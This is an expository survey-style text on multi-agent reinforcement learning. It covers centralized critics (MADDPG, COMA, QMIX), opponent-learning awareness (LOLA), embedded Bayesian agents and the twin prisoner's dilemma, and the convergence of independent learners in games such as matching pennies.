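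Leaving an agent out can also mislead someone trying to work out a system's aims. Many reinforcement learning algorithms have two learning parts, a critic that predicts the reward from each action and an actor that uses those predictions to choose actions. Kenton and colleagues consider a diagram in which the critic is the only agent and the actor is just a mechanism. Because the critic aims only at accurate predictions, a standard analysis of this diagram wrongly concludes that the system has no incentive to influence the world or its reward. In fact, the two parts together steer toward reward. The test identifies both the critic and the actor as agents.

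Kenton and colleagues also accept a coarser diagram in which actor and critic form one agent that seeks reward. Merging the two avoids the mistake of treating one as an agent and the other as a mechanism. Their proof that the procedure recovers the correct diagram assumes that the agents respond optimally to every change and that an experimenter can alter each part of the system in ways the agents can learn about. These assumptions are realistic in a small simulation but much less so for people or firms.

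### Training together and acting apart

The split between actor and critic lets a designer represent other agents during training only. The actor chooses actions, and once deployed it must rely on what the agent can observe. The critic isn't needed after training, so it can use information that the actor will never have. Centralized training with decentralized execution (CTDE) uses this difference.

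*Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe, Wu and colleagues, 2017) introduced a CTDE algorithm called multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient (MADDPG). Each agent has its own critic, which takes as input every agent's action and information about the state, such as every agent's observations. The critic estimates that agent's return, and the actor shifts its action in the direction that increases this estimate. Because each agent has a separate critic, MADDPG can train rivals as well as teammates.

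The main argument for the design is an identity. For any two sets of policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$,

$$P(s' \mid s, a_1, \dots, a_N, \pi_1, \dots, \pi_N) = P(s' \mid s, a_1, \dots, a_N) = P(s' \mid s, a_1, \dots, a_N, \pi'_1, \dots, \pi'_N)$$

Once the actions of all $N$ agents are known, their policies provide no further information about the next state or the rewards. In the matching game, the reward is 10 when both agents choose their first action, whether the partner's probability of choosing it was 0.8 or 0.3. A replay buffer that stores every agent's actions therefore still accurately records what each joint action led to, even after the agents' policies have changed.

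But the identity covers only one step, whereas a critic estimates the return over many. Suppose both agents have just played their first action, and the focal agent will keep playing it. If the partner plays its first action with probability 0.8 from then on, the joint action is worth $10 + 0.9 \times 80 = 82$. If that probability falls to 0.3, the joint action is worth only $10 + 0.9 \times 30 = 37$. A critic that learned the value 82 is then badly wrong, even though the game and the recorded reward are unchanged.

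MADDPG's update shows where the policies come back in. The critic moves its estimate toward the target

$$y = r_i + \gamma\, Q_i(\mathbf{x}', a'_1, \dots, a'_N)$$

where $\mathbf{x}'$ is the next state information and each $a'_j$ is the action that agent $j$'s policy would now choose there. (The algorithm uses slightly delayed copies of the policies and critic to keep the target steady.) Old records can thus help train a new estimate, but the critic has to keep revising its values while the actors learn. Conditioning on joint actions makes the one-step data stationary and leaves the value of the current joint policy nonstationary. Minimax-Q is in a better position here, because its target is the value of the game under optimal play, which does not depend on how anyone plays at the moment.

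After training, a MADDPG actor receives the same inputs as an independent learner with the same sensors. It has no explicit model of the other agents and no access to their observations. Those agents influenced which policy it learned, but the policy may treat them as just part of its environment.

*An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) reports that MADDPG is no longer widely used, but that researchers have extensively adopted its ideas, particularly the centralized critic. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2025), a survey, still describes MADDPG as prominent.

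### Dividing the credit within a team

Credit assignment becomes harder as a team grows, and Lowe and colleagues give a simple case. Suppose $N$ agents each choose one of two actions at random, and the team earns a reward only when all of them choose the first. One trial then points them in the right direction with probability $0.5^N$, or about once in a thousand trials for ten agents. (Their version pays for any unanimous choice, but at even odds that leaves no right direction to find, so the result needs one particular choice to be the rewarded one.)

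*Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (2017) introduced a method known as COMA that uses one centralized critic for the whole team to isolate each agent's contribution. The critic compares the value of what the team did with the average value of what could have happened if agent $i$ alone had acted differently:

$$A_i = Q(s, a_i, a_{-i}) - \sum_{b} \pi_i(b \mid o_i)\, Q(s, b, a_{-i})$$

The second term is the counterfactual baseline. It averages over agent $i$'s possible actions $b$, weighted by the agent's policy given its observation $o_i$, while holding the other agents' actions $a_{-i}$ fixed.

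Suppose one robot either delivers a package worth 10 to the team or fails, and a second robot can press a button worth 1, which it does half the time. If it presses and the delivery succeeds, the team receives 11 and the baseline is $0.5 \times 11 + 0.5 \times 10 = 10.5$. If it presses and the delivery fails, the team receives 1 and the baseline is 0.5. The advantage of pressing is 0.5 in both cases. Under raw reward, pressing during a failed delivery would seem much worse than not pressing during a successful one, because the team receives 1 rather than 10.

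This cancellation works only as well as the critic does. COMA trained faster and performed better by the end of training than other multi-agent actor-critic methods on a StarCraft combat benchmark, but according to the paper's conclusions, centralized critics become harder to train as the number of agents grows.

Other methods give each agent its own Q-values and learn how to combine them into a value for the team. Value-decomposition networks, or VDN, simply add them up, by the formula in *Weighted QMIX* (2020):

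$$Q_{\text{tot}}(s, a_1, \dots, a_N) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} Q_i(s, a_i)$$

During training, only the total of the agents' values has to match the team's reward, and training determines how that total is divided among them. The agents can then act separately, because the total is highest when each agent picks its own highest-valued action. The work of finding the best joint action therefore grows only in proportion to the number of agents.

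However, a sum cannot represent every team task. Suppose two hunters earn 10 if both chase the same large prey and nothing otherwise. In any sum, the values for "both chase" and "neither chases" must have the same total as the values for the two cases where only one hunter chases, but here the totals are 10 and 0.

*QMIX* (2018) relaxes the sum. A mixing network combines the agents' values into a total, and the only restriction is that raising any agent's value must never lower the total:

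$$\frac{\partial Q_{\text{tot}}}{\partial Q_i} \geq 0 \quad \text{for every agent } i$$

Other networks, called hypernetworks, set the mixing network's weights based on the state, so the agents' values can be combined differently in different states. The weights are never negative, so each agent can still find its part of the best joint action alone. The mixing network can now easily represent the case of the two hunters, for instance with a total that follows the smaller of their two values.

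The restriction fails when an agent's better action depends on what its partner does, as in the matching game:

| | Partner plays first | Partner plays second |
|---|---|---|
| Focal agent plays first | 10 | 0 |
| Focal agent plays second | 0 | 10 |

If the focal agent's own value for its first action is at least as high as for its second, monotonic mixing requires the upper number in each column to be at least as large as the lower one, which is false in the right-hand column. If the agent's value for its second action is higher, the lower number in each column must be at least as large as the upper one, which is false in the left-hand column. QMIX therefore cannot represent this table exactly, however large its networks are.

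An inexact table can still lead to a good choice. If all four joint actions appear equally often in the data, one best monotonic fit gives 10 to both agents playing their first action and 3.33 to everything else, so the agents choose matching actions. Another fit has the same squared error but makes the focal agent prefer its first action and the partner its second, so they earn nothing. In practice the agents would try that combination, see the zeros and revise their estimates, so the restriction need not keep them from correcting the mistake. But minimizing prediction error alone is not enough to make them coordinate.

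### What it costs to represent everyone

Shapley's two-player game has a single value to compute, but games with other combinations of interests can have several equilibria with different rewards. *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* (2021) gives this as one reason why Shapley's procedure has no counterpart for general rewards. The matching game, for example, has equilibria worth 10 and 5 a round, so an algorithm that needs one value for that state has to choose between them. Even agents that know the whole game will mismatch every round if one follows the equilibrium in which both play the first action and the other follows the one in which both play the second.

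A designer who controls both agents can easily fix this by selecting the best joint policy and breaking ties with a convention, such as always preferring the first action. This doesn't work for agents with different owners and interests. If matching on the first action gives one agent a reward of 10 and the other 5, and matching on the second gives the reverse, each agent prefers a different equilibrium, and the stochastic game doesn't determine which should give way. Littman's retrospective concludes that it is still unclear whether games with general rewards can be "meaningfully solved".

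The number of joint actions is easier to handle, because a neural critic can replace the table with a short list of inputs indicating each agent's action. The critic still has to predict well for joint actions it has rarely or never seen, and no choice of inputs guarantees that. VDN and QMIX make it easier to learn values and choose actions by restricting which payoff tables they can represent. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (2017) found both independent and fully centralized learners unsatisfactory. It predicts that as teams grow, most of the rewards an independent learner receives will be caused by other agents, and centralized learners will become even less practical.

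Minimax-Q adds computation because it solves a linear program at every learning step. Littman says approximate solutions may be enough, since the programs change slowly. In games where players take turns, such as backgammon, an agent can replace the program with a simple search over moves.

Access to the other agents is harder, and MADDPG's update needs their policies as well as their actions and observations. Where those policies are not available, Lowe and colleagues have each agent learn an approximate model of them from what the other agents observed and did. Those observations may also be unavailable. A poker opponent does not reveal their cards after every hand, and a driver at a junction leaves no record of what they noticed. An agent could model such people from its own observations, but it would then have the same problem of hidden information as an independent learner with memory.

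Minimax-Q needs to observe only the opponent's actions, not its rewards, because it assumes that their interests are exactly opposed and can therefore infer the opponent's rewards from its own. A designer can also use CTDE with simulated drivers or opponents and then deploy the actor among real ones. However, even if the critic models the simulated agents accurately, the resulting policy may not work well with real people.

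### What the learning is for

Many papers define a learning rule and then investigate whether agents that all use it converge to a Nash equilibrium. Shoham and colleagues ask why much of this research takes convergence for granted as the goal, and why so many results cover only two agents using the same rule.

Shoham and colleagues use rock-paper-scissors as a warning about equilibrium play. The game's only equilibrium is to choose each move a third of the time, which breaks even on average against any opponent. They say that the winners of the game's world championships never play this way. The 2005 champion, who beat a field of 495 in Toronto, claimed to read opponents' minds. Shoham and colleagues accept that equilibria are more informative in simple games with many repetitions, and that approximate equilibria have helped programs play poker.

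They separate five aims that researchers often conflate. Some researchers study learning to compute equilibria, to describe how people and animals adapt, or to find which learning rules are in equilibrium with one another. Others want to design a team that performs well together, or a single agent that earns a high reward against some plausible class of opponents. Equilibrium analysis seldom matters for a team, because its members cannot depart from the designer's algorithm. A single agent should be judged by its reward against the opponents it is likely to meet, and convergence to equilibrium is not a goal in itself.

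On this view, whether to represent every agent depends on the aim. CTDE suits the designer of a team, who already has access to all its members. Minimax-Q suits someone who expects a determined adversary. For an agent whose opponents seldom adapt, independent learning may earn more reward than either. Not everyone accepted this list of aims. Fudenberg and Levine (2007), in *An economist's perspective on multi-agent learning*, reply that only some of them matter for economics, and Stone (2007), in *Multiagent learning is not the answer. It is the question*, argues that game theory cannot usefully frame all of multi-agent learning.

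Shoham and colleagues also give an example in which knowing every action and payoff is not enough. In each cell, the row player's payoff comes first:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |

Down gives the row player a higher payoff than Up whatever the column player does. But if the row player always plays Down, an attentive column player will learn to play Left, which gives the row player 2 and the column player 1. If the row player keeps playing Up, the column player will learn to play Right, and the payoffs rise to 3 and 2. The row player can find this better outcome only by considering how its own moves change what the column player learns.

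## The case for predicting how other agents learn

The row player in Shoham and colleagues' game can reach the better outcome only by predicting what the column player will learn. Neither an induced MDP nor a stochastic game includes the column player's learning rule, so some researchers add that rule to the agent's model.

Hernandez-Leal and colleagues call an agent's learning rule a policy-generating function. It takes the history the agent has observed and returns a policy. Q-learning is one example. An agent that knew its partner's function could work out how each of its own actions would change the partner's history, and therefore the partner's next policy. Usually the agent does not know the function and has to spread its belief over several candidates.

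### Five responses to a partner that changes

Algorithms differ in how much of this they attempt. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues' five categories run from the least sophisticated to the most:

| Response | Example | Assumption about the other agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | Fictitious play | It draws its moves from a fixed distribution |
| Forget | WoLF-PHC | It changes gradually |
| Respond to target models | Minimax-Q | It belongs to a known type, here an adversary |
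| Learn models | RL-CD | It switches occasionally between steady policies |
| Theory of mind | Recursive modeling method | It is reasoning about the agent in turn |

Fictitious play counts how often the other agent has made each move and plays a best response to those frequencies. Like Claus and Boutilier's joint-action learner, it treats the other agent's behavior as fixed.

WoLF-PHC is a variant of Q-learning, and WoLF stands for "win or learn fast". It compares the expected value of its current policy with that of its average past policy. It learns slowly if the current policy is doing better and quickly if not. Faster learning makes old estimates fade sooner. Any method that forgets old data has to trade accuracy against how quickly it adapts. In the matching game, an agent that estimates a partner's probability of 0.3 from the last 20 rounds will typically be off by about 10 percentage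 points. Using 100 rounds cuts the error to under 5 points, but after the partner switches policies, the old data takes 100 rounds to drop out of the estimate completely.

RL-CD (reinforcement learning with context detection) keeps several models of its environment and uses whichever currently predicts best. When none of them predicts well, it starts a new one. This suits a prisoner's dilemma partner that plays tit-for-tat for a while and then changes to another fixed strategy, since the agent can reuse its first model if tit-for-tat returns. But the method is not suited to a partner that changes strategy because of what it has learned about the agent.

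The recursive modeling method addresses the case where agents reason about each other's reasoning. A goalkeeper who expects the striker to shoot right will guard right, but a striker who expects this will shoot left. This reasoning can continue indefinitely, so the designer has to choose where it starts and how many levels to include, and each level adds computation.

Theory-of-mind reasoning differs from predicting how another agent learns. Five of the seven theory-of-mind entries in Hernandez-Leal and colleagues' table of algorithms are for opponents that do not adapt during the interaction. Those five algorithms predict what a reasoning opponent will do now, but not what it will learn from the agent's current move.

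### Adding the partner's next update to the gradient

Foerster and colleagues (2018) built an agent that does take its partner's learning into account. They named the method LOLA, after the title of their paper, *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*. It starts from two agents with policy parameters $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ and expected returns $V_1$ and $V_2$. An ordinary policy-gradient learner changes $\theta_1$ in the direction that increases $V_1(\theta_1, \theta_2)$, as if $\theta_2$ were constant. LOLA instead evaluates the agent's return after the partner has taken one learning step of size $\eta$:

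$$V_1(\theta_1, \theta_2 + \Delta\theta_2), \qquad \Delta\theta_2 = \eta\, \nabla_{\theta_2} V_2(\theta_1, \theta_2)$$

If the step is small, a first-order expansion gives

$$V_1(\theta_1, \theta_2 + \Delta\theta_2) \approx V_1(\theta_1, \theta_2) + (\Delta\theta_2)^{\top} \nabla_{\theta_2} V_1(\theta_1, \theta_2)$$

The agent now differentiates this with respect to its own parameters. Both factors in the last product depend on $\theta_1$, so the result has three terms:

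$$\nabla_{\theta_1} V_1 \;+\; \eta\, (\nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2} V_2)\, \nabla_{\theta_2} V_1 \;+\; \eta\, (\nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2} V_1)\, \nabla_{\theta_2} V_2$$

The first term is the ordinary gradient. In the middle term, which distinguishes LOLA, the matrix measures how a change in the agent's policy would redirect the partner's learning, and $\nabla_{\theta_2} V_1$ measures how much the agent would gain or lose from the partner's change. LOLA omits the last term, which adjusts the agent's policy to the change the partner is already making but does not steer that change.

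Shoham and colleagues' game shows the middle term at work. If the row player plays Up with probability $x$ and the column player plays Left with probability $y$, their expected payoffs are

$$V_1 = 4 - x - 2y, \qquad V_2 = 2x + y - 3xy$$

The row player's ordinary gradient is $-1$, which moves it toward Down. The column player's gradient is $1 - 3x$, so the column player learns to play Right once $x$ exceeds one third. Raising $x$ lowers that gradient at a rate of 3, and lowering $y$ raises the row player's payoff at a rate of 2. The added term is therefore $\eta \times (-3) \times (-2) = 6\eta$, and the LOLA gradient is $-1 + 6\eta$. The row player moves toward Up whenever $\eta$ is greater than one sixth.

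If $\eta$ is only 0.1, the total is $-0.4$ and the row player still moves toward Down, although Up would give it a higher payoff in the long run. LOLA looks just one update ahead, so it gives little weight to influencing a slow learner. A more farsighted row player could play Up slightly more than a third of the time, just enough to keep the column player on Right, and get nearly 3.67, compared with 3 from always playing Up.

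LOLA became known for its results on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Foerster and colleagues gave each agent a policy that could react to both players' last moves. Two ordinary policy-gradient learners learned to defect, while two LOLA agents mostly learned something close to tit-for-tat and cooperated, even though each maximized only its own return.

Memory was essential to this. In a single round with the payoffs used earlier (5, 3, 1 and 0), defecting gains the partner 2 if the agent cooperates but only 1 if it defects. Cooperating more often would therefore teach the partner to defect faster, and LOLA's added term pushes the agent toward defection. With memory, the agent can make its cooperation depend on the partner's. Take an agent that always defects after a defection and cooperates with probability $p$ after a cooperation, facing a partner that cooperates with probability $y$ in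 every round. Over a long game, their average payoffs are

$$V_1 = 1 + 4y - py - py^2, \qquad V_2 = 1 - y + 4py - py^2$$

At $p = y = 0.5$, the agent's ordinary gradient is $-0.75$, because reciprocating cooperation reduces its own reward. The agent therefore lowers $p$, and if $p$ falls below one third while $y$ is still 0.5, the partner starts learning to defect as well. LOLA adds a term of $9\eta$ to the gradient, which exceeds 0.75 when $\eta$ is greater than one twelfth. The agent then becomes more willing to reciprocate cooperation, because it predicts that the partner will respond by cooperating more.

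### When both agents look ahead

LOLA's formula assumes that the partner is an ordinary gradient learner, so when two LOLA agents meet, each is wrong about the other. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) observes that methods of this kind often share this flaw.

The mistake can leave both agents worse off. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (Letcher et al., 2019) demonstrates this with a game whose payoffs can be pictured as two boats fishing the same water with efforts $x$ and $y$. Each earns twice its own effort, minus a crowding penalty of $(x+y)^2$. Ordinary gradient learners stop when their total effort reaches 1, and if they split it equally, both break even. A LOLA learner fishes harder because it predicts that the other will respond by fishing less. An ordinary learner would do so, but two LOLA learners both fish harder,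 and with $\eta = 0.25$ they settle at a total effort of 2. If they split that equally, each loses 2.

Modeling the partner as a LOLA agent too does not solve the problem if the partner does the same, because the partner is then still one level more sophisticated than the model of it. Letcher and colleagues instead scaled down LOLA's added term where it would prevent the agents from settling. Willi and colleagues (2022) trained two update rules together so that each would correctly anticipate the other.

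Lu and colleagues (2022) removed the need to assume a formula for how the partner learns. Their agent goes through its partner's whole course of learning many times and maximizes its total return over that course. The partner's updates become transitions in a larger environment, so the agent can again treat the problem as a single-agent one. However, the partner has to restart learning many times, which is rarely possible outside a simulator.

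*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* considers a more direct way out of the recursion by letting agents read each other's programs. One program, FairBot, cooperates in a one-round prisoner's dilemma if and only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Against a program that always defects, it finds no proof and defects. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each must first prove that the other will. This follows from Löb's theorem, which says that if a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then it can prove the statement itself. If there were a proof that both FairBots cooperate, both would find it and cooperate, so the theorem's condition holds and the proof exists.

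Reading a partner's program is little help if the program is a neural network with millions of unlabeled parameters. The paper therefore has a large language model write policies as ordinary source code and revise each agent's policy in response to its partner's. It reports success on several small coordination games and on a grid world where agents forage together. The method requires partners to disclose their code, which competing companies or strangers on a road are seldom willing to do.

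### Counting oneself as part of the world

Meulemans and colleagues argue that an agent's model is incomplete even when it includes every other learner. If the others are predicting the agent, their behavior depends on what the agent is like, so the agent must also model itself as part of the world to model them accurately.

They call a complete description of such a world a universe. A universe $\lambda$ gives the probability of every possible history of the agent's actions and percepts, where a percept is an observation together with a reward. It thus covers the agent's own behavior, including how it learns, along with everything else. An embedded Bayesian agent does not know which universe it is in. It gives each candidate a prior weight $w(\lambda)$ and predicts with the weighted average:

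$$\rho(h) = \sum_{\lambda} w(\lambda)\, \lambda(h)$$

A standard Bayesian agent, which Meulemans and colleagues call decoupled, has beliefs about its environment and revises them only when a percept arrives. An embedded agent also revises its beliefs after its own action $a$:

$$w(\lambda \mid h, a) = w(\lambda \mid h)\, \frac{\lambda(a \mid h)}{\rho(a \mid h)}$$

Weight shifts toward universes in which the agent was likely to do $a$. If the agent's partner also cooperates in most of the universes in which the agent cooperates, then cooperating makes the agent expect its partner to cooperate. The agent chooses its actions using these revised predictions.

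If the prior treats an agent's policy and its environment as independent, an embedded agent behaves exactly like a decoupled one. Meulemans and colleagues expect links between policy and environment to be common, because agents can share an origin, as two copies of one AI model do, or can arrive separately at the same solution to a problem.

Expecting other agents to be similar can also make learning faster. Over its lifetime, a Bayesian agent accumulates at most $-\log w$ more prediction error than an agent that knew the true universe, where $w$ is the prior weight of that universe. Suppose two agents each have one of 1,000 equally likely policies. If the prior treats the agents as independent, every pair of policies has a weight of one in a million, and the bound is about 20 bits. A prior that puts half its weight on identical pairs lowers the bound to about 11 bits if the agents are copies,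 and raises it to about 21 bits if they are not. Actual errors may be well below these bounds.

### The grain of truth

These predictions become accurate only if the agent has not ruled out the truth from the start. The grain-of-truth condition makes this precise. If $\upsilon$ is the true universe, there must be a constant $C > 0$ such that

$$\rho(h) \geq C\, \upsilon(h) \quad \text{for every finite history } h$$

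If the agent's prior gives the true universe any positive weight, its predictions converge to the true probabilities, even if the other agents never stop learning.

Two players using fictitious play in the matching game show what can happen when agents don't predict how others learn. Each assumes that the other draws its actions from some fixed distribution. Suppose the first player starts with imaginary counts of 1 for its partner's first action and 1.5 for its second, and the partner starts with these counts reversed. The first player expects the second action and plays it, while its partner plays the first. Each then adds what it saw to its counts and switches actions, so they mismatch again, and this repeats forever. Both come to believe that the other chooses each action half the time, and they expect about 5 a round, but they earn nothing. Neither can discover that the other alternates,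 because no fixed distribution describes that pattern.

A larger set of hypotheses would include alternation, but enlarging the set leads to a circular problem. An agent's best policy depends on its beliefs about the other agent. If we add that policy to the other agent's hypotheses, the other agent's best policy may change, and the first agent's hypotheses may not include the new one. The agents need a set of hypotheses that contains the best policies of agents who hold those hypotheses.

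John Nachbar showed in papers from 1997 and 2005 that such a set is hard to find. He proved that in many repeated games, if the agents' beliefs cover a suitably rich and varied set of strategies, then some agent's best response lies outside the set that the other can learn to predict. A penalty shoot-out suggests why. To predict and beat every keeper on some list, a striker would need a more complicated strategy than theirs, and a keeper who could predict that striker would need one more complicated still.

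Known solutions rely on an idealization called a reflective oracle. In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that may consult it, such as whether a program will output 1 with probability greater than one half. A program could ask this about itself and then do the opposite, which would make any definite answer false. The oracle avoids the contradiction by answering at random, so the program outputs 1 exactly half the time.

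Earlier work used reflective oracles to satisfy the grain-of-truth condition for decoupled agents. Meulemans and colleagues extend the result to embedded agents whose hypotheses include every computable universe. They also construct an alternative to reflective oracles, the reflective universal inductor, which answers questions about the agents' shared prediction model. It requires all agents to have the same prior and limits how many steps ahead they can plan.

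None of this contradicts Nachbar, whose theorem applies to beliefs that meet particular conditions. The existence proof shows that perfect mutual prediction is logically possible, but it is much weaker evidence that real learners can achieve it, because no computer can run these agents. Meulemans and colleagues also acknowledge that the agents all consult the same oracle, so their predictions already agree before they interact. Any practical approximation would probably violate the grain-of-truth condition, and nobody knows how much performance would suffer.

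They do see a practical counterpart in sequence models, such as those behind chatbots. A network trained on records of interacting agents predicts the next action directly, without working through what each agent thinks about the other. It can still fail when the future differs from its training data, as it usually does when every agent is learning. Experiments in 2026 used games with conflicting interests to test agents that infer what their co-players are like within an episode.

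### Playing against a copy

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an AI agent plays one round against an exact copy of itself. Each tries to maximize only its own reward and chooses without seeing the other's move. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, what the agent should do depends on how it relates its own choice to its twin's.

If the agent believes its twin's action is independent of its own, it expects the twin to cooperate with the same probability $q$ whatever it does. As with the coin model of a tit-for-tat partner, defecting then has an expected payoff of $4q + 1$ and cooperating only $3q$, so both twins defect and each earns 1.

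Suppose instead that the agent believes the two choices are linked. It gives probability $1 - \epsilon$ to both twins cooperating, a small probability $\epsilon$ to both defecting, and zero to their choosing differently. It expects 3 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates. $\epsilon$ must be positive because an agent certain that it would cooperate could not calculate what to expect if it defected. These expectations stay the same as $\epsilon$ shrinks to zero.

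Mutual cooperation here is a subjective embedded equilibrium, which Meulemans and colleagues define by two conditions. Each agent's policy must be a best response under its own beliefs, which may link the others' actions to its own. Those beliefs must also correctly predict what happens when all the agents follow their policies. Mutual cooperation is not a Nash equilibrium, because an agent that defected while its twin's choice stayed fixed would raise its payoff from 3 to 5.

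Cooperating can be better even if the agent is not certain that its twin will make the same choice. If the agent thinks its twin will match its choice with probability $s$, whichever choice that is, cooperating has an expected reward of $3s$ and defecting has an expected reward of $s + 5(1 - s) = 5 - 4s$. Cooperating is better when $s$ is greater than $5/7$, or about 71 percent.

Agents may also infer the link from experience. Meulemans and colleagues analyze two identical agents that play repeatedly without knowing that they are identical. Each maximizes only its payoff in the current round, so fear of retaliation cannot explain any cooperation. Suppose each agent starts with a probability of 0.2 that the other is its copy, and assumes that an agent that isn't a copy would be equally likely to cooperate or defect in each of the first few rounds. In the first round, the expected payoff is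 1.8 for cooperating and 2.6 for defecting, so both defect. Their matching moves raise the probability of a copy to one third, but defecting still has the higher expected payoff, 2.33 against 2. After another match, the probability is one half. Cooperating now has an expected payoff of 2.25 and defecting 2, so both switch to cooperation, and each further match raises the probability again.

If the agents assign a low enough prior probability to facing a copy of themselves, they may defect forever, which is also a subjective embedded equilibrium. Meulemans and colleagues favor a high prior on grounds of simplicity, since the description of a world with two identical agents is about half as long as that of a world with two different ones. This is a reason to take the hypothesis seriously before the agents have met, but it is little evidence that two particular agents from different developers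 are copies.

### Is a choice evidence?

Causal decision theorists reject the linked calculation. In their view, an agent should judge an action by what it causes, and the agent's move does not cause its twin's. The agent gains 2 by defecting if the twin cooperates and 1 if the twin defects, so it should defect. David Lewis defended this conclusion in 1979. Meulemans and colleagues side with evidential decision theory, which recommends the action with the highest expected payoff given that the agent takes it.

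A standard example makes the evidential view look bad. In it, a gene causes both a desire to smoke and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. On the evidential view, someone who enjoys smoking might quit because smoking would be evidence of having the gene, even though quitting would not lower their risk of cancer. Evidential theorists often reply that a person who already feels the desire learns nothing more about the gene from smoking. That reply may not apply to the twins, because an agent that is still deciding does not yet know what its twin will decide.

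Meulemans and colleagues answer that a choice is an event within the world, but causal reasoning treats it as an intervention from outside. Ignoring the connection between the twins makes the agent's predictions worse and leaves it with a payoff of 1 instead of 3. This is convincing as a point about prediction, but a causal decision theorist can agree that the twins will almost certainly match and still deny that this is a reason to cooperate. On that view, the cooperating twins do better because of the kind of agent they are, and each would still have received 2 more by defecting.

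The dispute matters less to someone designing both agents. A designer who writes one program for two copies causes both moves, and so has a causal reason to write a program that cooperates with its copy. The dispute also matters less in repeated games between learning agents. Each agent's actions there affect what its partner does later, so someone who rejects evidential reasoning entirely can still accept LOLA.

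### The same result with the partner as environment

An agent that treats its partner as part of the environment can also learn to cooperate with a copy of itself. Meulemans and colleagues describe a decoupled agent whose hypotheses include an environment that instantly copies its move. When the agent plays its twin, this hypothesis keeps making correct predictions, and if its prior weight is high enough, the agent starts to cooperate. The hypothesis is false because the twin isn't copying the agent's move, but believing it leads to the same actions as correctly believing that the partner is a twin.

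Even plain Q-learning can do this, because it averages the rewards that followed each of the agent's own actions. If two copies start the same, receive the same observations and use the same random numbers, their moves always match. Each gets a reward of 3 whenever it cooperates and 1 whenever it defects. If they explore with separate random numbers, their moves sometimes differ, and defecting starts to look better.

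Subjective equilibrium is a weak standard. Meulemans and colleagues prove that, for any fixed environment and any deterministic policies, some set of beliefs makes those policies a subjective embedded equilibrium, as long as the agents can be wrong about their rewards as well as about one another. For example, an agent may believe that departing from its routine would bring disaster. Its beliefs correctly predict everything that happens while it keeps to the routine, so it never finds out whether departing would be disastrous. Linked beliefs can make this worse, because the agent may take its own deviation as evidence that it lives in a bad world. Deliberate exploration can correct such beliefs, but the agent may not survive it if the danger is real.

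## Does learning converge when every agent treats the others as environment?

When every agent learns independently, each one keeps changing the problem the others are trying to solve. Such learners provably converge in some classes of games and cycle in others. Convergence can mean that the agents' current policies approach an equilibrium, or only that the average of their past play does.

### Matching pennies

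Matching pennies is a competitive version of the matching game. Two players each show heads or tails. Player 1 wins a penny from player 2 if the coins match and loses one if they differ. In the only equilibrium, each player chooses heads with probability 1/2.

Sanders, Galla and Shapiro (2011), in *Effects of noise on convergent game learning dynamics*, write player 1's probability of heads as $\tfrac12 + x$ and player 2's as $\tfrac12 + y$, so the equilibrium is at $x = y = 0$. Player 1's expected payoff is then $4xy$ and player 2's is $-4xy$. An independent gradient learner takes the other player's probability as constant and moves its own in the direction that raises its payoff. With step size $\eta$, the two updates are

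$$x' = x + 4\eta y, \qquad y' = y - 4\eta x$$

Squaring both and adding them gives the new squared distance from equilibrium:

$$x'^2 + y'^2 = x^2 + 8\eta xy + 16\eta^2 y^2 + y^2 - 8\eta xy + 16\eta^2 x^2 = (1 + 16\eta^2)(x^2 + y^2)$$

The terms in $xy$ cancel, and the squared distance from equilibrium grows at every step. With $\eta = 0.05$, it grows by 4 percent per step. If player 1 starts by choosing heads 60 percent of the time and player 2 starts at 50 percent, after 83 steps they are five times as far from equilibrium as they began. Soon afterward one of the probabilities reaches its limit of 0 or 1. A smaller step size slows the spiral but never reverses it.

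Sanders and colleagues found that players who reach this boundary typically settle into a cycle. If the players learn at different rates, one of them can win consistently, although both would break even at equilibrium.

The derivation assumes that both players update simultaneously and know each other's current probabilities. If they take turns instead, so that player 2 responds to $x'$ rather than $x$, the quantity $x^2 + y^2 + 4\eta xy$ stays constant. The players then circle the equilibrium forever, but their average policies approach it, with an error that shrinks in proportion to $1/T$ over $T$ steps. *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* (2025) proves this rate for a broader class of games.

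Other small changes to the update also bring the current policies to equilibrium. An "optimistic" learner replaces the current gradient with twice that gradient minus the previous one, a crude forecast of the next gradient. According to *Optimistic Gradient Descent Ascent in Zero-Sum and General-Sum Bilinear Games* (2022), this rule converges in zero-sum games of this form when the policies are unconstrained. In matching pennies with $\eta = 0.05$, it eventually shrinks the squared distance by about 4 percent a step. Sanders and colleagues study a "lagging anchor", which pulls each policy toward an average of its past values and can also stabilize the equilibrium.

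None of these learners represents its opponent as a decision-maker, so the spiral comes from a particular update rule and not simply from treating the opponent as environment. Play is also less stable when players learn from samples. Sanders and colleagues show that players with lagging anchors keep circling irregularly near the equilibrium when they estimate each other's policies from observed moves.

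### Why the single-agent proof fails

Q-learning provably converges in an MDP because each round of updates shrinks its errors. *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* sketches the argument. If no Q-value is off by more than $D$, then once the agent has updated every entry often enough, none is off by much more than $\gamma D$. After enough further updates, none is off by much more than $\gamma^2 D$, and so on. The argument holds only if the correct Q-values stay fixed, but they change when another agent is also learning.

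*The world of Independent learners is not Markovian* (Laurent et al., 2011) gives two formal conditions that together make the Markov property fail for an independent learner. The first is that learning paths diverge, meaning that different histories lead to the same state but leave the partner with different policies there. The second is that the effects of the partner's actions are observable, meaning that they show up in what the learner experiences. The current state and the learner's own action then no longer determine the probabilities of what comes next, because those probabilities also depend on the history.

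A learning partner in the matching game typically meets both conditions, because its past rewards affect how it plays and its play affects the focal agent's reward. The problem disappears if learning changes the partner's estimates but not its choices, or if the partner has no effect on the focal agent's observations or rewards.

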